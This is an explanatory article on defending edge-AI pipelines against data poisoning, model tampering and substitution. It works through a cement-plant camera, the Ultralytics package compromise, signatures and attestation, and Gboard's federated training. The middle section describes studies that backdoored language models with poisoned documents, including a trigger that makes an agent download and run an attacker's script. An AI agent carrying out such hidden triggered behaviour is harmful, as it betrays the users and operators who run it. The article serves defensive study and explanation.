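# Protecting the training data and model updates of AI on edge devices from tampering and poisoning

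## How data and models travel to and from edge devices, and where they can be altered

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on or near the device that collects its input, such as a phone, a camera, a car or an industrial controller. Organisations choose it because a local model responds quickly, needs little bandwidth and keeps working when the network fails. According to guidance from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security that took effect on 15 July 2026, developers usually train models centrally, in the cloud or on their own premises, and then deploy them to devices, which often still rely on the cloud for updates.

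Edge devices send images, recordings and sensor readings to a training set, where they are often mixed with material from the web, and finished models are sent back to the devices. The training-data pipeline is the series of steps by which people gather, move and store the data and turn it into a model or a model update. Anyone who changes something in that pipeline, or changes the model on its way back, can change what the device does without touching it. The device is also an easy target. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, contrast cloud servers in hardened buildings with devices in factories, public places and remote sites, which strangers can physically reach and whose small processors leave little room for heavy security software.

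### One camera from end to end

In *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11*, Bestari and Zulfa (2026) describe a camera system they installed at a cement plant in West Java, Indonesia, to check a rubber conveyor belt for tears, holes, punctures and repair patches. A small unnoticed tear can rip the belt lengthwise and stop production. The paper is about maintenance and doesn't discuss attackers, but it describes almost every step at which one could gain access to the system.

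The first step was collecting 1,233 original images. About three quarters of them (922) came from Roboflow Universe, a public site where people share labelled pictures. The rest came from videos and photographs taken at the plant and from frames saved by a program on the camera's computer. Anyone who can edit a public source like this can carry out data poisoning, which means adding or changing training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Rare classes are the most vulnerable to this. For example, the public images contained 689 labelled tears but only 42 labelled holes, and the plant's own photographs showed tears and patches. Without those 42 labels, the model would probably have had very few holes to learn from.

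Data can also be altered before any file exists. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) notes that a new exposure setting, a colour mismatch or a hidden resizing step changes the data that reaches the model without any change to the application code. The paper is describing accidental faults, but someone with access to the camera's settings could cause them on purpose.

The images were then stored and prepared for training. A script turned the outlines around each defect into rectangles, and Roboflow's software made three altered versions of each training picture (flipped, rotated, blurred, recoloured), so one false label would become three. The researchers then divided the pool into 2,661 training images, 231 validation images and 115 test images. If a false label enters the pool before that split, it can end up in the test images too, and a model that reproduces the attacker's labels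 will score well on them. The finished model found about 73 percent of the marked defects in the validation images, so an operator who sees it miss a hole has no particular reason to suspect sabotage.

Data collection continues after the first model is trained. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) describes a plant whose inspectors judge the cases that the system flags and label them for the next round of training. Because yarn lots, dye batches and patterns change, the plant also has to refresh its store of "normal" examples on a schedule. At each refresh, a careless or hostile labeller could introduce bad labels. The paper sensibly recommends investigating any sudden change in how often the model flags cases, but a patient attacker could avoid causing one by corrupting the data gradually.

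For training, Bestari and Zulfa used a cloud machine and Ultralytics, a widely used open-source library for computer vision, so the quality of the model depended on a supplier with whom the cement plant had never dealt. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, warns that developers may unknowingly take data or ready-trained models from malicious or compromised suppliers. Such a model can carry a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, which can survive further training on clean data.

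The trained model was too large and in the wrong number format for the small accelerator chip at the plant. Storing its weights as 8-bit integers, a step called quantization, cut its size by about three quarters, and the model was then compiled for the chip. The camera therefore loads a different file from the one that came out of training, so a security check of the original file does not cover the one in use.

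That file has to reach a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer in a sealed metal box beside the belt. An attacker might edit the file (tampering) or replace it with a different or older model (model substitution), either in transit or after it arrives. An attacker might also change the deployment scripts instead of the model. *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT* (2026), which covers the same class of small computer, treats this as an equal danger because a changed script can switch detection off.

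The camera system processes 30 to 40 frames a second and shows a defect within 70 to 90 milliseconds, during which the belt moves about 20 centimetres. A person currently looks at the result on a screen. Bestari and Zulfa plan to connect the system to the plant's controllers so that it can stop the belt by itself. A bad model would then act on the belt without a person checking its results first.

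### Other routes in, and two routes out

Many devices get their models in other ways than the cement camera did, and the route largely decides whose approval the device relies on.

A manufacturer can build the model into the operating system image. On small devices, the developer commonly compiles all the software into a single image (Moran, 2021, *IoT Firmware Update Architecture*), so checking the image also checks the model. Phone makers and other vendors may also run an asset service, a server that delivers models and similar files separately from the operating system, so they can replace a model without a full system update. A model can also arrive inside an app, in which case the app's developer, a third party, chooses it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often download apps from third-party stores and can modify them after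 installation. The review lists one attack on the step that prepares an app's input for its model, with a success rate of 81.56 percent across 320 apps.

Developers also download models from public hubs such as Hugging Face. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that model files are large, opaque and hard to inspect. The folder that contains them can also include code that runs as soon as the model loads. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker changes the wrapper code and metadata but not the weights, then uploads the bundle again, and others mistake it for the official release. Comparing only the weights with the original would not reveal the tampering.

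Lastly, machines that never go online can receive updates from a USB stick. Moran's architecture supports this by bundling the update with its signed description. These machines cannot check with a server whether the update on the stick is still the current one.

In the other direction, devices send out either raw data, like the photographs of the belt, or model updates. In federated learning, devices train on their own data and send a server only the resulting changes to the model. A hostile participant can then skip the data and send a crafted update, which is called model poisoning. Sen and Dasgupta explain that the server has trouble spotting this attack because it cannot see the local data, and honest devices with unusual data also send unusual updates.

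### Who could interfere

An outsider has no account with the project but can post pictures to a public collection, upload a lookalike model or break into a server. A compromised device is a genuine camera or phone that has valid credentials but is under someone else's control. Insiders (labellers, engineers, administrators) already have permission to change things. An upstream supplier provides a dataset, a library, a starting model or a conversion tool, and may itself have been broken into.

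Device owners are easily overlooked as potential attackers. They can open the case, copy the storage and write back different contents. They may also have a motive. For example, a plant manager tired of false alarms might prefer a less sensitive model. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a manufacturer that wants to hide its model from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves".

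| Step | Who could interfere | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Outsider, compromised device, device owner | Data poisoning |
| Storage and labelling | Insider, upstream supplier of data or labels | Data poisoning |
| Training | Upstream supplier of the library or starting model, insider | Tampering with the ingredients |
| Shared training across devices | Compromised device, device owner | Data poisoning, model poisoning |
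| Compression | Insider, upstream supplier of the conversion tool | Tampering |
| Publication | Insider, outsider with stolen credentials | Tampering, model substitution |
| Download | Outsider on the network or on a mirror server | Tampering, model substitution |
| Installation and use | Device owner, outsider with physical access | Tampering, model substitution |

The last column names attacks by what the attacker manipulates. A backdoor is a result of an attack, and an attacker can create one by poisoning data, sending crafted updates or editing the finished weights. Usage of "model poisoning" varies. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, also lists it under supply-chain attacks. Reserving the term for crafted updates in shared training is useful because the defences differ. A signature check can expose an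 edited file, but it can't expose a poisoned update from an attacker-controlled phone in a federated system, because the phone's signature is valid.

### What each check proves

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. If the engineer at the cement plant gets the right hash from a source she trusts, and the file on the Raspberry Pi gives the same value, she knows the file has not been altered since the hash was made. A hash printed beside the model on a download page is weaker evidence, because an attacker who can replace the model there can usually replace the hash too.

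The developer computes a digital signature from the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but that person may not have checked the file carefully or may have stolen the key. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends that organisations sign configuration files and rules as well as models, and verify the signatures before loading. In one of its examples, an attacker causes harm without altering the model by raising the threshold of a pressure alarm from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch.

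A correctly signed file can still end up on the wrong machine. To prevent this, an update can include a manifest, which is a signed list of its files with their hashes and the conditions for installing them. In Moran's architecture, the device uses the manifest to check that the update is meant for its type of device and is newer than what is already running, and to determine where to store it. A companion document, *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* from the internet standards body IETF, links each entry in the manifest to the threats it should stop. A device can also require two signatures, so that the author of a model cannot install it on critical equipment without the operator's consent.

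Provenance is a checkable record of where data or a model came from and what was done to it. For the belt camera, the record would name the Roboflow images, the version of Ultralytics, the machine that ran the training and the compiler that produced the final file. This is very useful after an incident because the plant can find out whether bad data or tools went into its model. The record proves the history of the data and tools, but not their quality.

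The checks so far apply to files, whereas attestation is a hardware-backed statement of which software a machine is running. In the scheme of Birkholz and colleagues, a device collects signed measurements of its own software, with each layer measuring the next before starting it. A verifier compares the measurements with reference values, and a third party, such as the server that hands out models, uses the result to decide whether to deal with the device. The standard describes the result only as a system in a good state "for some value of 'good'". A camera running a poisoned model passes if the reference value describes that model.

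Attestation is often used with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine. A model inside a TEE is much harder for other software on the device to read or change. Sen and Dasgupta note that TEEs slow the work down, that some leak information through side channels such as timing, and that many of the smallest chips lack a full one. Researchers have also put much of their effort into secrecy. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that half of the defences they reviewed address theft of the model or related intellectual property, while about a quarter of the attacks involve such theft.

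This list omits encrypted connections because they protect a model only in transit. Suppose the camera fetches its new model over TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The camera can verify that it has reached the right server and that nobody altered the file on the way. But if an intruder replaced the model on that server the night before, the camera still receives the replacement. Moran's architecture protects the manifest and the file themselves, partly because updates may travel by broadcast or through another company's delivery network, where no secure channel connects author and device. If the developer signs updates with their own key, the camera rejects the intruder's replacement because the intruder cannot produce a valid signature. But if someone relabelled the holes months earlier, the developer unknowingly signs the corrupted model and the camera accepts it.

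### Authentic and sound

Ultralytics, the library behind the belt camera, went through a version of this in December 2024, well before Bestari and Zulfa's paper. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) comes from the Python Package Index, the public site that distributes the library. An attacker got malicious code into four releases. For the first two, he or she planted it in a cache that the project's automated build process used, and the project's own workflow then built the package, published it and attached a provenance record. In TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*, the company's founder, Glenn Jocher, likewise places the injection in the deployment workflow itself. (The headline is loose: what changed was the software package.)

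The provenance record was accurate because the releases had come through the project's normal workflow. Gooding (2024), writing for the security company Socket, rejects Ultralytics' claim that the attack bypassed PyPI's provenance signing, and says the attacker altered the build "while still producing signed provenance". Investigators could still use the record to conclude that the fault lay in the source code or the build, not in a stolen upload password. For the other two releases, the attacker used an old upload token that nobody had revoked. Those versions were detectable because they had no provenance record.

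The hidden code mined cryptocurrency, which did relatively little harm. An attacker with the same access could presumably have tampered with the models that users trained with the library, which would have been much harder to notice.

A file is authentic if it is exactly the file that the right party approved. It is sound if it does what the people who depend on it expect and nothing hidden. The first two bad Ultralytics releases were authentic but unsound, as a properly signed belt model would be if it had learned from false labels. The reverse also happens. An unsigned copy that a colleague brings on a USB stick may work perfectly. Cryptographic checks can establish whether a file is authentic, as long as the keys are safe. To judge whether it is sound, somebody has to examine the data, test the model on images from outside the original pool and monitor it in use, and all of that can still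 miss a behaviour that appears only with the attacker's trigger.

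## Poisoned documents in collected training data

The cement plant's 42 labelled holes were an easy target because there were so few of them. Language models learn from billions of words of web text, but a few hundred bad pages can still poison them. In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of every size they tried.

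### 250 documents

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). At one byte per parameter, the smallest takes up about 0.6 gigabytes and would fit on a phone, while the largest takes up 13 gigabytes and needs a laptop with plenty of memory. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half that amount of data and on twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each combination three times.

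Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and a long run of random words and symbols. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears in its input, then produces gibberish. For example, Anthropic says someone could put the trigger on a website so that models produce gibberish when they retrieve the page.

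To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token. A value of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text was visibly damaged. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. At 250 documents, perplexity rose latest and least in the smallest model, by about 240 compared with roughly 400 to 500 in the others, so the number of documents required is only roughly constant across model sizes.

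The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The last column below shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if success had required poisoning the same share of the training data as for the smallest model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
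| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of this length, and the number would grow with the model, making larger datasets harder to poison. But if 250 documents are enough, a larger dataset only gives the attacker more places to put them. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

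Anthropic notes that attackers have mostly struggled to get any chosen page into a training set, and that an attacker who could guarantee one page could make it longer. The exact number of poisoned documents may therefore matter less to attackers than it seems.

Most companies that put a language model on a device will adapt an existing one instead of training their own, so a second experiment is closer to their situation. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a mix of clean examples and poisoned ones that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

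### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish for the main experiment because they could measure it straight after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Before release, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and the study did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives this. It also did not test models with more than 13 billion parameters. In a smaller test, the researchers planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, then continued training on clean data. The backdoor slowly weakened, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

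A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful behaviour through every stage of training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poison. Three stages of clean training then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The poison taught the agent to download and run a script from the attacker's server whenever it saw a file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could appear in ordinary work at Anthropic, so the attacker would not need to plant the trigger.

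After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. The figure was 51.9 percent for the mid-sized model and 13.1 percent for the smallest, which is the most likely to run on a phone. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the poisoning.

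This is worrying, but it took far more than 250 documents. By the researchers' own numbers, 0.1 percent of the data came to about 500,000 documents. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents and used a rare string of characters as the trigger, the attack worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, in a single training run. All three models also saw the same amount of clean data, so the experiment can't settle whether the count or the share matters for this behaviour. (Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 study as evidence that poison survives later training, which is the very question Souly and colleagues left open.)

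*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that a milder behaviour, favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, was much less likely to survive later training. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, the poison raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction training. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained. The effect therefore faded more in larger models, whereas in the experiment by Hu and colleagues it persisted more in larger models. The two experiments used different training recipes and taught very different behaviours, a fixed command and a slight preference, so it is too early to say that small models are safer.

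Graf and colleagues also examined how poisoned text gets from the web into training data, a step that the 250-document study skipped. They considered comments under web pages, which appeared on 3.4 percent of the 181,857 pages sampled. When the researchers inserted their own text into stored copies of pages with comments, 71.9 percent of the insertions survived text extraction, and 5.5 percent of those survived the quality filters. Multiplying the three percentages gives 0.13 percent, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. Automated posting could reach that many.

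That estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the figure of 250 came from 1,680-token documents, so the same number of pages would carry much less poison. Some developers also have another model rewrite web text before training. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues measured most thoroughly may therefore be one of the easier ones to filter out.

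### Links that change after the check

Attackers can also poison data that somebody has already inspected. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied image collections published as lists of web addresses with captions. Maintainers publish lists because storing hundreds of millions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures separately and may receive different ones from those the maintainer saw.

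The simplest way to exploit this is to buy expired domain names. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already lapsed. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, in their own copy of LAION-400M. The model they trained on it misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of cases. They also bought a few of the real domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack.

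A stored hash detects such a swap. The maintainer computes a hash of each picture at collection, and the user's download program hashes the downloaded copy and discards it if the two hashes don't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes made with SHA-256, a standard hash function.

A hash can reveal that a picture has been replaced only if it is computed from the picture itself and the download script checks it. LAION-5B had earlier included hashes of only the address and caption text, which would stay the same if someone replaced the picture. Two older collections of faces did include hashes of the pictures, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection verified them.

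Strict checking also shrinks the dataset. Of 3.3 million pictures in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites routinely resize and re-encode pictures, which changes their hashes just as sabotage would. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes and would keep more of the pictures, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that passes the check.

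Checking hashes doesn't help if the data was already bad when somebody recorded the hash. Wikipedia, for example, publishes a copy of all its articles twice a month and copies them in a predictable order, so an attacker can insert a falsehood just before an article is copied. Volunteers may remove it within the hour, but it stays in the published copy, and the hash will match for everyone who downloads that copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5 percent of English articles this way if nobody took countermeasures such as blocking accounts.

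They propose that Wikipedia hold each copy back for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. They estimate that this would catch 90 percent of malicious edits, up from about 50 percent with a five-minute window. A subtle falsehood that no moderator notices would still get through.

### False readings from devices in the field

Data from an organisation's own devices does not come from the open web, but an attacker can still tamper with the device, its connection or the labels. Sen and Dasgupta list three ways of corrupting a sensor's data: injecting made-up readings, replaying old genuine ones and imitating the signal of a real source. If someone replays vibration readings from when a pump was healthy while it is wearing out, a maintenance model trained on those records will learn that pumps fail without warning.

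*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) tested the effect of mislabelled data on a shared model trained across a network of vehicles. The experiment flipped training labels at 25, 47 or 70 nodes, where 47 was half of the nodes that had data. Each label at the chosen nodes had a 25 to 100 percent chance of being wrong. The vehicles shared model updates, but the attack changed only their data. Overall accuracy fell. The paper acknowledges that a real attacker might not know in advance which nodes to poison, so the results are probably towards the more damaging end of what a real attack would do.

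Even the smallest of these attacks involved about a quarter of the nodes, a far larger share than 250 documents among billions of words. But the aims differ. False examples meant to make a model worse at everything have to compete with correct examples of the same situations. A backdoor only has to teach the model a response to a rare trigger, which the clean data hardly ever contradicts. *Online AutoML* (2026) cites evidence that poisoning 2 to 5 percent of the training data is enough to degrade a classifier significantly. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) likewise relates a language model's general loss of quality to the poisoned share of its data. A percentage therefore still seems a reasonable measure for general sabotage but a poor one for backdoors.

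Catching bad readings is difficult, partly because the attacker can choose what they look like. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares several kinds of poisoned network traffic, including extreme values, which an outlier filter has a fair chance of finding, and malicious traffic adjusted to resemble normal traffic, which such a filter is likely to miss. According to a survey cited in *Online AutoML*, edge systems that learn from live data are especially vulnerable because they have no offline stage at which someone could check the data first.

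*Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) tested whether language models could find and correct activity labels that had been deliberately flipped on motion recordings. Every recording in the test was poisoned, so the experiment can't show how often the models would wrongly flag an unpoisoned one. A hospital or factory would need to know that before using this method, since most of its recordings are presumably unpoisoned.

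### Signing at capture, and staged scenes

A device can also sign each reading as it takes it, using a private key in a protected chip, such as the trusted platform modules that Sen and Dasgupta describe as anchors for a device's identity. When the belt camera takes a picture, the chip would sign a hash of the picture together with the time, the camera's identity and a running number. The server that collects training data can then reject a picture that was edited on the way or came from an unregistered device. The running number lets the server detect replayed pictures, which still have valid signatures.

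The signature covers only what reaches the chip. If someone holds a photograph of an undamaged belt in front of the lens, the camera produces a correctly signed picture of a fake scene. Warming a temperature sensor with a hairdryer likewise produces a signed false temperature. A device owner can also open the case and feed a false signal into the cable between sensor and chip, without staging anything. The signature doesn't cover labels either, because an inspector adds them after the camera has signed the picture.

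A second camera or an inspector's visit makes staging a scene harder, because the attacker has to fool that check as well as the first camera. Signing still helps against forged pictures, which are the attacks that scale best. An outsider can send thousands of them to a server from anywhere, but has to stand beside the belt to stage a scene.

For media files, *AI Data Security* recommends a related technique called content credentials, which are signed metadata that records where a file came from and how people have edited it. The US National Security Agency published this guidance in May 2025 with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance also quotes a warning that this metadata alone does not show whether the content is "true".

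### The May 2025 guidance on data provenance

The agencies wrote the guidance for organisations that use AI in daily operations, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Its central provenance measure is a signed, append-only database that records where the data came from and every later change, so that no single person can alter the data unnoticed.

In rough outline, the engineer at the cement plant would check the downloaded pictures as well as she can, leave out anything suspicious and sign the set when it arrives. When the preparation script flips or rotates a picture, the database would keep the result as a new entry with a note of the change. The altered picture needs its own entry anyway, because it no longer matches the original's hash. An inspector who corrects a label would sign the correction. Before each training run, the system would verify the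 database's certificate, and if that failed, the team would stop the run and audit the data.

If the holes later turn out to be mislabelled, the plant can find out who changed the labels and when. It can also work out which models to retrain, provided it has kept a record of which data went into each. But the database will still accept a false label from an inspector with a valid account.

For linked datasets, the NSA and its partners adopt the hash checks that Carlini and colleagues proposed, and add that maintainers should periodically download the data again and examine anything that has changed. Raw web crawls have no trusted original to hash, so the guidance suggests accepting, for example, a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, since an attacker would then have to poison many of them. It advises organisations that lack the resources for proper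 checks not to use web-crawled data until better trust infrastructure exists.

A company that downloads a finished model can't inspect its training data, so the agencies recommend asking the supplier to certify that the data included nothing known to be compromised. Because this covers only known problems, a supplier could honestly give the assurance for a model trained on 250 poisoned documents that nobody had found. The agencies largely acknowledge this limit and call the filtering of web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor".

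Some of the monitoring advice is of little use against backdoors, because a backdoored model may show no decline in accuracy. The agencies suggest that a slow decline points to natural changes in the data and an abrupt one to an attack.

They also recommend outnumbering the poisoned examples with clean data so that the model "forgets" them, provided there are few. The study by Souly and colleagues, published five months later, is evidence against relying on this. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor from the same 250 documents as the smallest model, despite seeing more than 20 times as much clean text. Clean training after the poisoning did weaken the backdoor that switched languages, so the advice may have some value at that stage. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot directly measure whether the backdoor is gone.

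## Training on phones without collecting their data: Google's Gboard keyboard

The May 2025 guidance tells organisations to sign, log and audit their training data, which assumes that someone is allowed to look at it. Nobody is allowed to look at the text used to train Gboard, Google's keyboard app for Android phones. Gboard's small language models run on the phone, where they suggest the next word and correct typing errors. The most useful training data is what people actually type, which can include usernames and credit card numbers, so Google trains on this text without letting even its own engineers read it. This protects the phones' owners, but it also means that nobody can search the data for poisoned examples.

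### One round of training

Gboard's original method is federated learning, in which the phones do the training. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) dates the proof of concept to 2017. Training runs in rounds, as Google described in a white paper, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023).

A phone qualifies for a round if it is on WiFi, plugged in and sufficiently charged, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Its owner can opt out in the settings. The server picks hundreds or thousands of the phones available at that moment. It picked 6,500 per round for one Japanese model.

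Each chosen phone downloads the current model and has it predict words in the owner's text. After each batch of predictions, the phone shifts the model's weights slightly towards values that would have predicted the text better. After the last batch, it subtracts the downloaded weights from the final ones and sends the difference, called the update, to the server, while the text stays on the phone.

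The server combines the updates by federated averaging:

w′ = w + (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + nₖΔₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Here w is the old model and w′ is the new one. Δ₁ is the first phone's update and n₁ is the number of examples that phone trained on, and so on for all k phones. Suppose one weight is 0.50, and three phones with 100, 300 and 600 examples send changes of +0.20, −0.10 and +0.05. The weighted average is (20 − 30 + 30) / 1,000 = 0.02, so the weight moves to 0.52. If every phone counts equally, the formula becomes a plain average.

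The new model is the starting point for the next round. After enough rounds, sometimes several thousand, engineers may compress the final model, test it and send it to Gboard's users, including many whose phones took no part in the training.

Google also wants to stop the model from memorising one person's text. The server limits how far any one phone can move the average, and the training algorithm adds random noise. The aim is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the finished model would come out almost the same with or without any one person's data. In February 2022, a next-word prediction model for Spanish became the first in Gboard with such a guarantee.

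Some phones had more influence on Gboard's Japanese model than others. Over 38 days and 3,000 rounds of training, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Daly and colleagues explain that the server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or when few others were. Someone who kept many phones permanently on their chargers would presumably have had them picked more often than average.

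### Three phones and their masks

An update can still reveal a lot about the text used to compute it. Google promises in its white paper that its service doesn't log individual updates or let anyone see them, but phone owners can't check this. Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server see the sum of many updates but no individual one, so owners don't have to trust Google as much.

Suppose Ana's phone has to send the number 5, Ben's 12 and Chloe's 8. All sums wrap around at 100, as a clock wraps around at 12. Each pair of phones first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 40 for Ana and Ben, 71 for Ana and Chloe, and 23 for Ben and Chloe. One phone in each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

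| Phone | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | + 40 + 71 | 16 |
| Ben | 12 | − 40 + 23 | 95 |
| Chloe | 8 | − 71 − 23 | 14 |

The server adds 16, 95 and 14 to get 125, which wraps around to 25. This equals 5 + 12 + 8 because each mask was added once and subtracted once. The 16 alone reveals nothing about Ana's update, since for any number there is a pair of masks that would turn it into 16. Real phones mask every weight in the update this way. For a weighted average, the server needs two such sums, one of the weighted updates and one of the example counts.

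If Ben's phone drops off the network before it sends anything, his masks stay in the total and spoil it. To fix this, phones usually give each other backup pieces of their secrets beforehand, so that the remaining phones can help the server remove the leftover masks. This takes several exchanges of messages, and Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, say that the need to keep phones online throughout has limited the method's use. Still, in June 2023 Google launched a next-word model for US English trained with both secure aggregation and differential privacy.

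The protocol assumes that the server's operator follows the rules, even if they are curious about individual updates. A dishonest operator could invent Ben and Chloe, have both send zero, and read Ana's update from the sum. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) lists such fake participants, known as a Sybil attack, among the main unsolved problems of secure aggregation. The masks also make poisoning harder to detect, because they hide malicious updates as well as honest ones.

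Even the combined data from many phones can sometimes reveal too much. Gboard needs to find words that people have started to type but that its dictionary lacks, such as "COVID-19" when it was new. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes a version in which secure aggregation merged the phones' word lists. The server couldn't tell who had typed a word, but it could read every word on the merged list, including any that only one person had typed. Google's stricter alternative built up each word one letter at a time from the phones' noisy votes. It needed about 500,000 users for each letter position, so it worked poorly for languages with few speakers.

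### Data that only a named program can read

Google's newer design, confidential federated computation, lets a server process readable data, but only inside programs that the phone approved before uploading anything. Those programs run in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on AMD server processors, which shields them even from the people who run the machine.

A long-running program called the ledger holds the decryption keys inside a TEE. Before uploading, the phone receives the ledger's public key, an attestation report and an access policy. The report covers the server's firmware, operating system and program. The policy lists the hashes of the programs that may process the data and how often they may do so.

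Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) explain in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* that the phone then checks for proof that both the ledger program and the policy appear in Rekor, a public transparency log that people can add to but not edit without being noticed. If the proof is missing, the phone doesn't upload. Otherwise it encrypts its data, binds the policy to it and sends the package to ordinary storage, where it is unreadable.

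When a server program later requests the key, the ledger compares the program's attestation with the policy. If a Google engineer added a line that printed out people's sentences, the altered program would have a different hash, and the ledger would not release the key. The engineer could publish a new policy that allows the altered program, but data that phones have already uploaded would stay bound to the old one. The new policy would also appear in the log, which can't prevent a bad policy but lets outsiders discover one, provided that somebody reads the log and understands the code.

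The ledger also counts how often a program has used the data. If an analyst could repeat the same noisy calculation many times, averaging the results would cancel out the noise and reveal the private values. For the same reason, nobody may rewind the system to release a result again with fresh noise. Daly and colleagues give the example of a training run that publishes a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. It may resume from a state saved at the end of any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because it would then publish the round-200 model a second time with fresh noise.

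### From counting words to training models

Google first used the new design for analytics, which produces statistics about what happens on phones. Training instead produces the weights of a model, which then goes back to phones and runs there.

| Deployment | Kind of work | What a phone uploads | What Google gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, original design | Training | Model update | Averaged updates |
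| New words in Gboard, March 2025 | Analytics | Encrypted list of unknown words | Common words with noisy counts |
| Pixel Recorder, October 2025 | Analytics | Encrypted transcripts | Noisy counts of topics |
| Android SafetyCore, May 2026 | Analytics | Encrypted measurements | A noisy total |
| Gboard, new design, September 2026 | Training | Encrypted training data | A model trained with noise |

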